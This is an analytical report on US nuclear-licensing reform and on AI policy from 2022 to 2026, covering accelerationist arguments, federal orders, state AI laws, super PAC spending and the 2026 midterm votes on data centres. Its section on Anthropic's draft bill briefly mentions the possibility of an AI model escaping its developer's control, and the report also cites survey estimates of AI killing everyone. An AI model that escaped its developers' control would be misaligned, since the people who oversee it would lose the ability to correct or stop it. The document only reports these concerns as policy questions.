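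A weaker version of the claim is defensible. Safety rules raised the cost of reactors and slowed construction, and with steadier rules utilities would probably have finished more of the plants they had begun. Even ten more large reactors replacing coal could have prevented almost 1,900 deaths a year around 2000. But regulation was not the main reason utilities stopped ordering reactors in the mid-1970s, and no plausible set of rules would have led to a thousand reactors. Looser rules might also have led to another accident, a risk these estimates leave out.

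### New instructions for the regulator

Congress acted on the stronger version of the claim anyway. The Senate passed the ADVANCE Act by 88 votes to 2, and President Biden signed it in July 2024. The act required the NRC to rewrite its mission, regulate efficiently and not "unnecessarily limit" the use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society. It also cut licensing fees for advanced reactors and set a 25-month limit for reviewing some applications to build at existing nuclear sites. In January 2025, the NRC adopted a new mission statement that describes its work as "enabling" the safe use and deployment of nuclear technology.

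President Trump went further with Executive Order 14300 of 23 May 2025. It gave the NRC 18 months to decide on any application for a new reactor and 12 months to decide on any application to keep an existing one running. It also required the agency to revise its regulations by November 2026 and to reconsider whether its radiation rules should assume that any dose, however small, adds some risk of cancer.

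Reformers have good examples, such as NuScale, an Oregon company that spent more than $500 million preparing its small reactor for NRC approval and did not get final certification until 2023, six years after it applied. They also argue, more fundamentally, that the public blames a regulator for a reactor accident but never for the people who die from coal smoke because a reactor was not built. A regulator in that position will ask for too much safety. Congress's new mission statement for the agency is a reasonable response, since it makes the agency consider the harm its caution can cause. But NuScale's case also shows the limits of faster licensing. Its first customers, a group of utilities in Utah and nearby states, dropped their project ten months after certification because the expected price of the electricity had risen by half and too few towns had agreed to buy it.

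By late October 2026, the NRC had finalised one major change to its reactor rules under the order. Companies may now support a commercial application with test data from demonstration reactors authorised by the energy or defence department. *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) records that applicants must still meet all of the NRC's requirements and identify any differences in design, site or hazards between the demonstration reactor and the proposed one. Harvey Brooks, the physicist who wanted a prototype before Fermi 1, might have approved, provided the demonstration reactor had run long enough to reveal unexpected problems. The summary of the rule in the NRC's *NRC Reviews of Reactor Designs Previously Authorized by U.S. Department of Energy* also repeats the new mission statement's phrase about the "safe and secure use and deployment" of the technology.

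Larger changes were still proposals. In July the agency proposed dropping its fifty-year-old principle that radiation doses should be "as low as reasonably achievable". McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power*, reports that the maximum doses would stay the same and that plants would have to take stricter precautions as workers' doses approached them. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, said the agency was "just removing the ambiguity". The Energy Department has already abandoned the principle. In September the NRC proposed a broad overhaul of its licensing and oversight rules, which Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* links to the order's instruction to encourage new nuclear power.

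The old principle is ambiguous, because regulators and companies can argue endlessly about what is reasonable, but it mainly reduces doses that are already below the legal limit. American rules allow a nuclear worker 5 rem a year. On the usual assumption of a 5 per cent cancer risk for every 100 rem, receiving the maximum for twenty years would add about 5 percentage points to a worker's risk of cancer, while receiving a fiftieth of it would add about 0.1. The effect of the change therefore depends on whether companies keep doses low when the rules no longer require them to try, as the NRC expects they will.

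Several former heads of the agency worry more about its independence. In February 2025 Trump had ordered independent agencies to submit their important rules to the White House for review. Allison Macfarlane, who chaired the NRC from 2012 to 2014, warned that a nuclear regulator must be free of political and industrial influence, and cited Japan before the Fukushima accident as a case where it was not. Gregory Jaczko, her predecessor, called the May order a "guillotine" for the country's nuclear safety system. In June Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a commissioner and former chairman, without giving a reason.

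Jaczko had become an opponent of nuclear power, so his alarm is less surprising than Macfarlane's. Her comparison with Japan is imperfect, since the NRC, unlike NISA, is a separate agency with a large technical staff. But a deadline and the threat of dismissal also push commissioners toward approval. If the staff have doubts about a design after 17 months, the commissioners can refuse the licence or approve it with conditions, as the Atomic Energy Commission did for Fermi 1 in 1956. The president, who wants to quadruple nuclear power, can now dismiss them for refusing.

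## Pro-acceleration advocacy and AI oversight, 2022–2026

Many people who blame regulators for the decline of American nuclear power want to keep regulation from holding back AI too. Some want faster AI because they think growth is good in itself. Others have invested in AI, are building it, or fear that China will build it first. Since January 2025 the federal government has given these advocates much of what they asked for, but Congress has refused their largest request, a ban on state AI laws.

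### Three versions of the argument

*Tech Strikes Back*, a sympathetic history of effective accelerationism (e/acc) in *The New Atlantis*, dates the movement to a May 2022 tweet by "Beff Jezos". *Forbes* later identified him as Guillaume Verdon, who runs the computing company Extropic. In July 2022 the founders posted *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which tries to derive a political position from physics. They argue that matter with a supply of energy tends to rearrange itself to capture more. Life is one result, and intelligence helps living things find resources. In their account, companies and states are larger organisms that compete for resources, and capitalism is a form of intelligence that directs resources to the useful ones. They claim that regulators cannot steer such a complicated system because their models of it are too simple, and that regulators also suppress variety,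 which slows adaptation. On variety, they cite the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster when its members differ more.

Even if the physics were right, it would not follow that people should help the process along. A reader commented under the post that a doctor could use the same reasoning to leave a cancer patient untreated, since her body would return useful nutrients to the soil. Fisher's theorem also describes a population in which the unfit die out and the rest carry on, so it is no reassurance about an experiment that might kill everyone, which was Eugène Huzar's fear in 1855. The founders are more moderate in conversation than in the *Notes*. According to The New Atlantis, both Verdon and his pseudonymous co-founder Bayeslord say they support alignment, the effort to make AI act in people's interests, and object only to letting fear determine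 what gets built.

Marc Andreessen's manifesto of October 2023 draws partly on e/acc. 404 Media's *Marc Andreesen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* points out that he links to two of the movement's anonymous leaders and repeats their language. But his main arguments come from economics. He cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that inventors keep only about 2 per cent of the value they create. He concludes that slowing AI will cause deaths, which he calls "a form of murder". He also borrows Lewis Strauss's phrase "too cheap to meter" and applies it to intelligence as well as energy. He quotes the Atomic Energy Commissioner Thomas Murray with approval, though Murray cast the only vote against the Fermi 1 permit.

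The harshest critics call all this authoritarian. Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile*, by the former technology executive Mike Brock, compares the manifesto to twentieth-century fascism. Some of the evidence is real, since Andreessen lists the Italian Futurist Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, who later supported Mussolini, as a patron saint and adapts a line from him. But three sentences that Brock presents as quotations do not appear in the manifesto, including the one he treats as its clearest rejection of democratic oversight. Andreessen's contempt for regulators is far from support for dictatorship. He writes that liberal democracies should be strong, and he names authoritarianism among his enemies.

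Vitalik Buterin, who founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, offered an alternative in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He agrees that delay does great harm and thinks American drug regulators are far too cautious. But he regards AI as a new kind of mind that might overtake people, and cites a 2022 survey in which machine-learning researchers put the chance of AI killing everyone at 5 to 10 per cent on average. He also argues that progress does not automatically repair the damage it causes, since the ozone layer is recovering because governments signed a treaty.

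Buterin wants to speed up technologies that favour defence over attack, an approach he calls d/acc. His examples include faster vaccines, cleaner indoor air, more secure phones and tools that help people spot false claims online. If buildings filter out viruses, a government has less reason to order people to stay at home. He distrusts plans that give a small group great power over AI, and cites the OpenAI board's failed attempt to dismiss Sam Altman.

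Buterin admits that many technologies are hard to classify, and it is unclear how much clean air or secure phones would help against a machine much cleverer than its makers. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) went further. He suggested first making companies legally liable for harm and, if that proved insufficient, building a global "soft pause" button for industrial-scale computing hardware. Buterin, who calls himself a techno-optimist, was thus prepared to consider a stronger control than any the US government has imposed. In April 2026, Andreessen's firm published a debate, *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (a16z, 2026), in which he and Verdon still disagreed about whether anyone can steer AI.

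### Ideologues, investors, laboratories and China hawks

Oldenburg and Papyshev use Andreessen's manifesto to represent accelerationism because the camp has few formal organisations. This is reasonable for comparing texts, but it hides disagreements within the camp that matter for the law.

| Group | Main reason for wanting speed | What they usually ask of government |
|---|---|---|
| Ideologues, such as the e/acc founders | Growth and intelligence are good in themselves | To leave the market alone |
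| Investors, such as a16z | Returns, and room for new companies | One light federal law, aimed at harmful uses and not at building models |
| Laboratories, such as OpenAI and Anthropic | To build the technology first and influence how it turns out | A single national standard, help with electricity and data centres, some testing |
| Those who mainly want to beat China | American military and economic advantage | Public money, tighter security, limits on chip exports |

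Some people belong to more than one group. Andreessen, for example, is both an ideologue and an investor. The China hawks are often at odds with the other groups. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a government programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop human-level AI, which is the kind of central planning that e/acc opposes. China hawks also want to keep advanced chips from Chinese companies, while the chipmaker Nvidia wants to sell them. In December 2025 President Trump sided with Nvidia on the H200, one of its better chips.

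AI executives differ from one another as well. In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) examined 14 texts from 2017 to 2025 for signs of this doctrine, an excessive trust in technology's power to solve social problems. He listed 19 people with great influence over AI, including the heads of the leading companies and partners at venture firms that had backed OpenAI or Anthropic, and chose two texts each by the seven who had written most on the subject. He labelled sentences as expressing or opposing the doctrine, gave each label a weight of one or two, and adjusted for text length.

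Each text received two scores. Adherence is the points for the doctrine minus the points against it. Balance is the smaller of the two totals divided by their sum, so it ranges from 0 for a completely one-sided text to 0.5 for an even mixture. A text with 10 points for and 5 against has an adherence score of 5 and a balance score of 0.33.

The typical text leaned moderately towards the doctrine, but scores varied widely. Andreessen's two texts were among the most one-sided in its favour, while a 2023 speech by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was strongly opposed. Five of the seven authors became more favourable over time. Google's Sundar Pichai, for example, moved from slightly critical in 2020 to strongly favourable in 2025. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft became less favourable after ChatGPT launched in late 2022.

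The finding that executives disagree is better supported than the finding about risk. Pérez-Urbina reports that 13 of the 14 texts acknowledged dangers, then justified, managed or resolved them in ways that supported the doctrine. But he scores one point against the doctrine when an author admits a risk and two points for it when the author proposes a technical remedy. An engineer who says that a model might be dangerous and suggests a better safety test therefore scores as more of a believer than one who says nothing. The sample omits 12 of the 19 executives, including Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. As Pérez-Urbina recognises, two texts per author are also too few to distinguish a change of mind from a change of audience. He does not try to measure whether these texts influenced policy.

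### Are they the heirs of Technocracy?

Anton Cebalo argues in The Brooklyn Rail that today's technology leaders have revived the American Technocracy movement of the 1930s. He sees in both groups a belief that technology drives history, a wish to measure everything and an impatience with voters. He quotes the investor Peter Thiel, who wrote in 2009 that he no longer thought freedom and democracy were compatible. Cebalo concedes that today's leaders may never have heard of the earlier movement, and that they do not want to replace capitalism.

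Those concessions leave little case for descent in the ordinary sense. The known personal link is Elon Musk's grandfather, Joshua Haldeman, who died when Musk was two. Cebalo also notes that the investor Balaji Srinivasan imagines a tribe of technology supporters dressed in grey, the colour of the Technocrats' uniforms. A simpler source for the grey is a popular 2014 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, which had already called people of this type the "Grey Tribe" to distinguish them from red Republicans and blue Democrats.

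The pro-acceleration texts are evidence against the movement's descent from earlier technocrats. The e/acc *Notes* attack "technocratic control" and credit the philosopher Nick Land with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence. The technocrat Howard Scott wanted to abolish prices, whereas Andreessen considers them the best source of information an economy has. Pérez-Urbina mentions a closer relative, the Californian Ideology of the 1990s, which combined libertarian economics with the hope that technology would let people bypass political institutions.

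The USC reading guide *Silicon Valley-isms* defines accelerationism broadly enough to include replacing democratic government with systems run by engineers, entrepreneurs or algorithms. Accelerationism in that sense clearly resembles earlier technocratic movements, but the definition fits Thiel's circle much better than it fits Verdon or Buterin. People can also come to distrust ordinary politics without inheriting that distrust from anyone. In practice, AI's investors behave more like the Pereire brothers, who financed railways and negotiated with ministers, than like Scott, who waited for the price system to collapse.

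### The case for lighter rules

Their best argument is that delay causes deaths, which are real even though nobody can name the victims. Suppose that AI would prevent two million deaths a year, and that a law postponed it by one year. Two million people would die as a result. If the alternative were a catastrophe that killed eight billion people, the delay would save more lives than it lost, on average, only if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than one in 4,000. Someone who accepts the survey figures Buterin cites will think that easily possible, but Andreessen, whose manifesto acknowledges no risks from AI, will not. The calculation also assumes that a pause makes people safer, which may be false if less careful developers use the time to catch up.

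A company that sells software nationwide also has reason to worry about facing fifty sets of rules. State legislators introduced more than a thousand AI bills in 2025, though they passed only a small fraction. The clearest example of the problem is Colorado, which in 2024 adopted a broad law on discrimination by automated systems, covering uses from hiring to lending. The governor voiced misgivings when he signed it, and in 2025 the legislature postponed it because businesses and officials could not agree on how it should work. A federal law could settle such questions by setting one national standard, or it could override state rules without replacing them, which would remove protections. The advocates have often been vague about which kind they want.

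Their third argument is that regulation protects large companies. If compliance costs a million dollars a year, a company with revenue of a billion spends 0.1% of it on compliance, while a start-up with revenue of five million spends a fifth. The New Atlantis reports suspicions that OpenAI and other large laboratories were courting the government for this reason. The argument is stronger against laws like Colorado's, which also cover small companies that only use AI, than against the state laws aimed at the most advanced models, which place their main duties only on very large developers.

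### What changed in Washington

President Biden's order of 30 October 2023 used a Cold War law on industrial production to make companies report very large training runs (above 10²⁶ calculations) and share the results of their safety tests. Andreessen had political access before the order. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) reported that Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader of the Senate, listened to him, and that he would be a star guest at Schumer's AI forum six days before the order.

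Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, along with dozens of Biden's other orders, and signed a replacement three days later, promising to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. He had made this promise in December 2023, seven months before Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz endorsed him. They cited technology policy as a reason, so the promise was probably more a cause of their support than a result of it. The companies' gains were limited because the Commerce Department had proposed a permanent reporting rule but never finished it.

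In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its staff still test models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, under voluntary agreements. But Lutnick also made it the industry's main contact in government and told it to resist burdensome foreign regulation. The centre therefore has a mild form of dual mandate, though it has no licensing power to abuse. Britain's Labour government had already renamed its own AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February. Ministers there were also moving from "safety" towards national security, although e/acc had little political presence in Britain.

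The AI Action Plan followed in July 2025, with more than 90 proposed measures. Several of the officials responsible for it came from technology investment, including the venture capitalist David Sacks, who was the president's adviser on AI, and Sriram Krishnan, a senior policy adviser and former partner at a16z. Krishnan had also commented on a draft of Buterin's essay. The plan called for faster permits for data centres and proposed steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome rules. Under the plan, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was to review earlier cases that might hold back innovation, and in December it cancelled a 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service. The plan also called for research into how models work internally and screening of synthetic DNA orders, both of which safety researchers had wanted for years.

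On the day the plan was released, Trump ordered a programme to export complete packages of American chips, models and software, with government help in financing them. The Commerce Department began setting it up that October. The programme resembles Atoms for Peace more than Hayek's ideas, because it is meant to tie other countries to American technology before a rival does. Buyers must obey American export controls, but the programme has no equivalent of Atoms for Peace's nuclear inspectors.

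Congress, however, did not block state AI laws, despite two attempts in 2025. In May the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing them as part of a large budget bill, with support from Sacks and many technology companies. Forty state attorneys general and seventeen Republican governors objected, some because they wanted to protect children or musicians, others because they disliked the federal government overruling states. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. That margin exaggerates the opposition, because senators who had backed the ban gave up after a compromise collapsed. A second attempt, through the annual defence bill, failed in December.

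Trump then acted alone, through an executive order on 11 December 2025. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome and withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. He also gave Sacks's office a role in the work. The Justice Department created the task force in January 2026, and in March the White House sent Congress proposals for a federal law that would override many state AI laws. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so the state laws stand unless a court or Congress overrides them.

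By the autumn of 2026 the main federal proposal was the FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Then Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would test the models and report any such danger within 72 hours. The laboratories could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

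Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it already was. The draft would also override some state laws. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the company called this wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, noted that it was unusual for the laboratory best known for promoting safety to be on the defensive. The word "imminent" deserves most of the criticism, because a model that makes biological weapons easier to build may be dangerous for months before anyone can point to an imminent attack, and by then the developer may have released it.

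Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. The four kinds of evidence about influence give different answers for each measure.

| Measure | Advocates present? | Their wording? | Timing | Likely without them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeal of Biden's order | Some, during the transition | Little | Trump's promise came before the investors' endorsement | Yes, he revoked dozens of orders that day |
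| Renaming of the AI Safety Institute | Indirectly | "Innovation" | Fits | Probably, since Britain made a similar change |
| Action Plan and export programme | Yes, in senior posts | Much of it | Fits | In part, because of rivalry with China |
| Ban on state laws, rejected | Yes, as lobbyists and officials | Yes | Fits | They lost |
| December 2025 order | Yes, with a role written into the order | Yes, but common among business groups | Followed two defeats in Congress | Doubtful |
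| FRONTIER Act | No clear evidence | No clear evidence | Fits | Probably |
| Anthropic's draft | A laboratory wrote it | Thresholds from a California safety law | Fits | No |

Investors and their allies have the strongest claim to having shaped the December order and parts of the Action Plan. The wording is weaker evidence of this than it looks, because business groups were complaining about a "patchwork" of state privacy laws long before e/acc appeared. The movement's own ideas left hardly any trace. Officials usually justified these measures by citing China, and none cited thermodynamics. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, but that view is too general to show that he drew on Andreessen or Verdon.

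### States, the FTC and a delayed model

Advocates of lighter rules had their clearest state victory in September 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047. The bill would have required safety plans for models that cost more than $100 million to train, and let the state sue over serious harm. OpenAI, Meta, Google and a16z had all opposed it and made their views known to Newsom. His stated reason for the veto differed from theirs. He said the bill regulated models by their size rather than by how people used them.

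A year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53. Since January 2026 it has required the largest developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. Anthropic supported it and later used its thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion in the federal draft. SB 53 uses those numbers to define the risks that companies must plan for and disclose, but the draft would use them to limit when the government could intervene.

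Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act about a week after Trump's December order, which suggests that the threat of lawsuits did little to deter her. The law takes effect in January 2027 and requires companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Industry lobbying had weakened it. Before signing, Hochul obtained changes that cut the fines and dropped a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of severe harm. The changes also brought the law closer to California's, which weakened the complaint that states impose conflicting rules.

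Trump's appointees at the FTC were less friendly to the AI laboratories than the Rytr decision implied. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law, and had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Later that month, according to Axios, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The FTC can do this without an AI law because it already has the authority to act against companies that mislead the public. It can punish false statements about safety, but it cannot license models or require tests before release.

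In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further, introducing a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development. The bill has not passed. *Reason* magazine criticised it as broad enough to outlaw existing systems.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. He said that no incident had prompted the decision. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since other developers would carry on and Anthropic would continue smaller-scale research. Six weeks before the announcement,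 Anthropic's draft bill had proposed letting the government stop a model only in narrow circumstances. The two positions are compatible if Anthropic trusts its own judgement about when to slow down more than the government's.

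## Public opinion, elections and the reaction against AI, 2025–2026

Most Americans trust neither the AI companies nor the government to handle AI well. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports answers on both from a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults. Other pollsters got similar results with different questions, including YouGov (2026), Gallup in *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) and CNN in a poll that Good Morning America reported in June. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) has the longest series on general feeling about AI.

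| Date in 2026 | Pollster | What people were asked about | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Pew | Confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 67% not too much or none |
| February | Pew | Confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% not too much or none |
| February | YouGov | Trust in AI | 58% not much or none |
| June (published) | CNN | Trust in AI developers to do what is best for their users | 69% "a little" or "not at all" |
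| June | Pew | How the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel | 52% more concerned than excited, 9% more excited |
| Not given | Gallup, with Bentley University | Whether AI does more harm or more good | 39% more harm, 9% more good, 52% equal amounts |

These answers show more wariness than hatred. About half of American adults now use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, and the largest group in Gallup's poll thinks AI does as much good as harm. People can also distrust the regulator and still want regulation. In a 2025 survey, Gallup found majorities for government rules and testing by independent experts, alongside support for American progress in AI. Party loyalty also affects the answers. The share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI rose from 54 per cent in 2024 to 74 per cent in 2026, after Trump replaced Biden.

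People who work in AI are much more hopeful than the public. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) cites Pew surveys from 2024 in which 56 per cent of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17 per cent of the public. Asked about AI's effect on how people do their jobs, 73 per cent of experts and 23 per cent of the public expected it to be positive. The experts know the technology better, but they also earn their living from it and are not necessarily authorities on the labour market.

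### Two networks of super PACs

In August 2025, investors and AI executives launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, with about $100 million. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The group's largest backers were a16z, Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. At the launch, it promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China overtake the United States, according to *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). It wanted one national set of rules in place of state laws.

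The group copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024, and the two shared a strategist, Josh Vlasto. The group had a Democratic arm and a Republican arm, and its advertisements did not always mention AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes one that cost about $372,000 to air and praised a Republican candidate as a "MAGA warrior". Its closest reference to AI was a mention of technology investment to "defeat China".

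The opposing network, Public First, wanted stronger safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to its nonprofit, Public First Action, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines". *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the use of the money on elections. The restriction probably achieved little, because a nonprofit with several donors can spend the restricted money on its other work and save the rest for campaigns. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reports that Public First Action gave nearly $10 million to its Democratic super PAC that spring. Dario Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to another of the network's super PACs.

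The two networks disagreed less than their advertising suggested. According to an article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, both accepted some guardrails and wanted to protect children online. They disagreed mainly over preemption, and even there they were not complete opposites.

### Alex Bores and the New York primary

The networks' most expensive fight was the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's RAISE Act, came second to Micah Lasher. According to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million for him.

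Leading the Future had defeated Bores, its chief target, but the winner, Lasher, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, campaigned on AI safety and supported a moratorium on new data centres. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, argued that the attacks had made Bores a serious contender. Bores had been polling in single digits before they began and finished within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin may be right, but his explanation leaves out the $15 million that Public First spent promoting Bores. Asked about the result, Vlasto said only that his group would keep backing candidates who supported a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails".

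### Counting the money

Published totals for AI money in the 2026 elections range from $23.5 million to $250 million, mostly because they count different things.

| Total, million dollars | What it covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 23.5 | Spending by Leading the Future's network up to June | Michigan Public |
| 50.7 | Spending by both networks, primaries only | Sledge |
| 79 | Spending by all AI super PACs on House and Senate seats, whole cycle | Stan |
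| More than 140 | Money that Leading the Future and its affiliates said they had raised by the spring | Axios |
| 250 | Spending by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together | White |

The figure in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) is the lowest because it came early. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives the highest, which includes about $170 million from the cryptocurrency industry. Subtracting that leaves roughly $80 million for AI, which matches Stan's total, also taken from White's tracker. The $140 million in Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* is money raised, not money spent. Leading the Future had just over $20 million left in November, so much of its money evidently went to something other than congressional races. Some went to state politics, including the Florida governor's race, and announced totals can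 also include pledges and money held by affiliated groups.

### The November results

After the New York primary, the super PACs grew cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

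Most of the Republicans whom either network backed in close races lost. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", although its own Republicans had also done badly. The strong Democratic result is a simpler explanation for both networks' losses. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Democrats won the House and the Senate. They also won in places such as Kansas, where they had not taken a Senate seat since 1932. Few Republicans in close races could have survived that, however much AI money they received.

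Leading the Future had described its aim in July as building "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions". By that standard, money spent on safe seats is not wasted, since the winners will sit in Congress and may remember who helped them. But spending on safe seats makes win rates nearly meaningless. Fairshake claimed to have backed winners in 86 of 93 races. White found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of 18 competitive ones, and she argues that AI super PACs had the same pattern of easy wins and expensive losses. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

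### Forty votes out of forty-one

Voters were more clearly opposed to data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models. On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, 21 of them in Ohio. The industry lost 40, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta 2026). Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres, including five complete bans and twelve partial ones, and rejected all 13 that favoured them. The industry's one win was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for large developments. *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley 2026) reports that the industry lost 46 of 47 votes that year, up to mid-November.

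Nine of the 41 measures were only advisory, and the towns were not a random sample, because a question usually reaches the ballot where a project has already caused a dispute. But national surveys also found opposition. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that large majorities of voters, including most Republicans, opposed having a data center built in their community. An Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of all adults found less opposition, at 49 per cent, and little difference between the parties over AI.

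It is doubtful that this decided any seats in Congress. More than half of voters said in exit polls that data centres were a major factor in their vote, but in an NBC poll in October, only 3 per cent had called them the country's most important issue. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) describes post-election polling in which AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1 per cent. Most of the difference comes from the questions, since a voter can have several major factors but only one top issue.

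Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) argues that the low figures are misleading, because voters' top concern was the cost of living and their main complaint about data centres was the price of electricity. The article also admits that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. It attributes this to candidates in both parties having turned against data centres, which left Democrats little to campaign on. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had grown more sceptical of them before he lost his seat. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) points to the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia with hard-line positions on data centres. These governors will have more influence over construction than most members of Congress.

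### A bill to ban superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar introduced in September 2026, was the most radical proposal in Washington and targeted AI systems rather than buildings. According to a critical article in *Reason*, the bill would also ban any system with certain "precursor" traits and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The list of precursor traits is probably why the article says the bill would cover existing systems.

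Casar has since named a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. The new Democratic majorities could consider either idea. But Trump can veto whatever they pass, and neither the ballot measures nor the exit polls covered superintelligence.

### What people are objecting to

In *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*, written for the Cato Institute, Gardner (2026) distinguishes between AI's role in the campaign, its influence on voters' decisions and the effect of the results on policy. The distinction is sensible because a town can reject a data centre without having a view on how the government should test models.

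The local votes were largely about resources. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists water, electricity, land and noise among voters' worries, and *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) stresses utility costs and pollution. The wording of some measures also reflects concern about resources. In Grove City, Ohio, voters must now approve any development that uses more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts of power or 500,000 gallons of water a day, whatever its purpose. Developers could answer many of these objections by paying for their own power supply, and opposition might then shrink without any new rule on AI.

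But some voters disliked what data centres were for. Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, said in a *Newsweek* discussion that people in his focus groups called the buildings "soulless" places where "nobody actually works", and that some feared more surveillance. When he explained that data centres also ran Netflix and satellite navigation, they answered that those services already worked well enough.

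Jobs are a more general worry. In Pew Research Center's June survey, 71 per cent expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over twenty years, up from 64 per cent in 2024. Young adults' views have changed most. The share of people under 30 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31 per cent in 2021 to 55 per cent in 2026. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, met young union members in Michigan who feared for careers they had just begun.

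Children's safety mattered more in arguments over legislation than in the election results. Concern about it helped turn state officials against preemption in 2025, and advocacy groups later gave harm to children as one of their main reasons when they urged Democrats to refuse Leading the Future's support. But both super PAC networks say they want to protect children, so the issue did little to separate their candidates.

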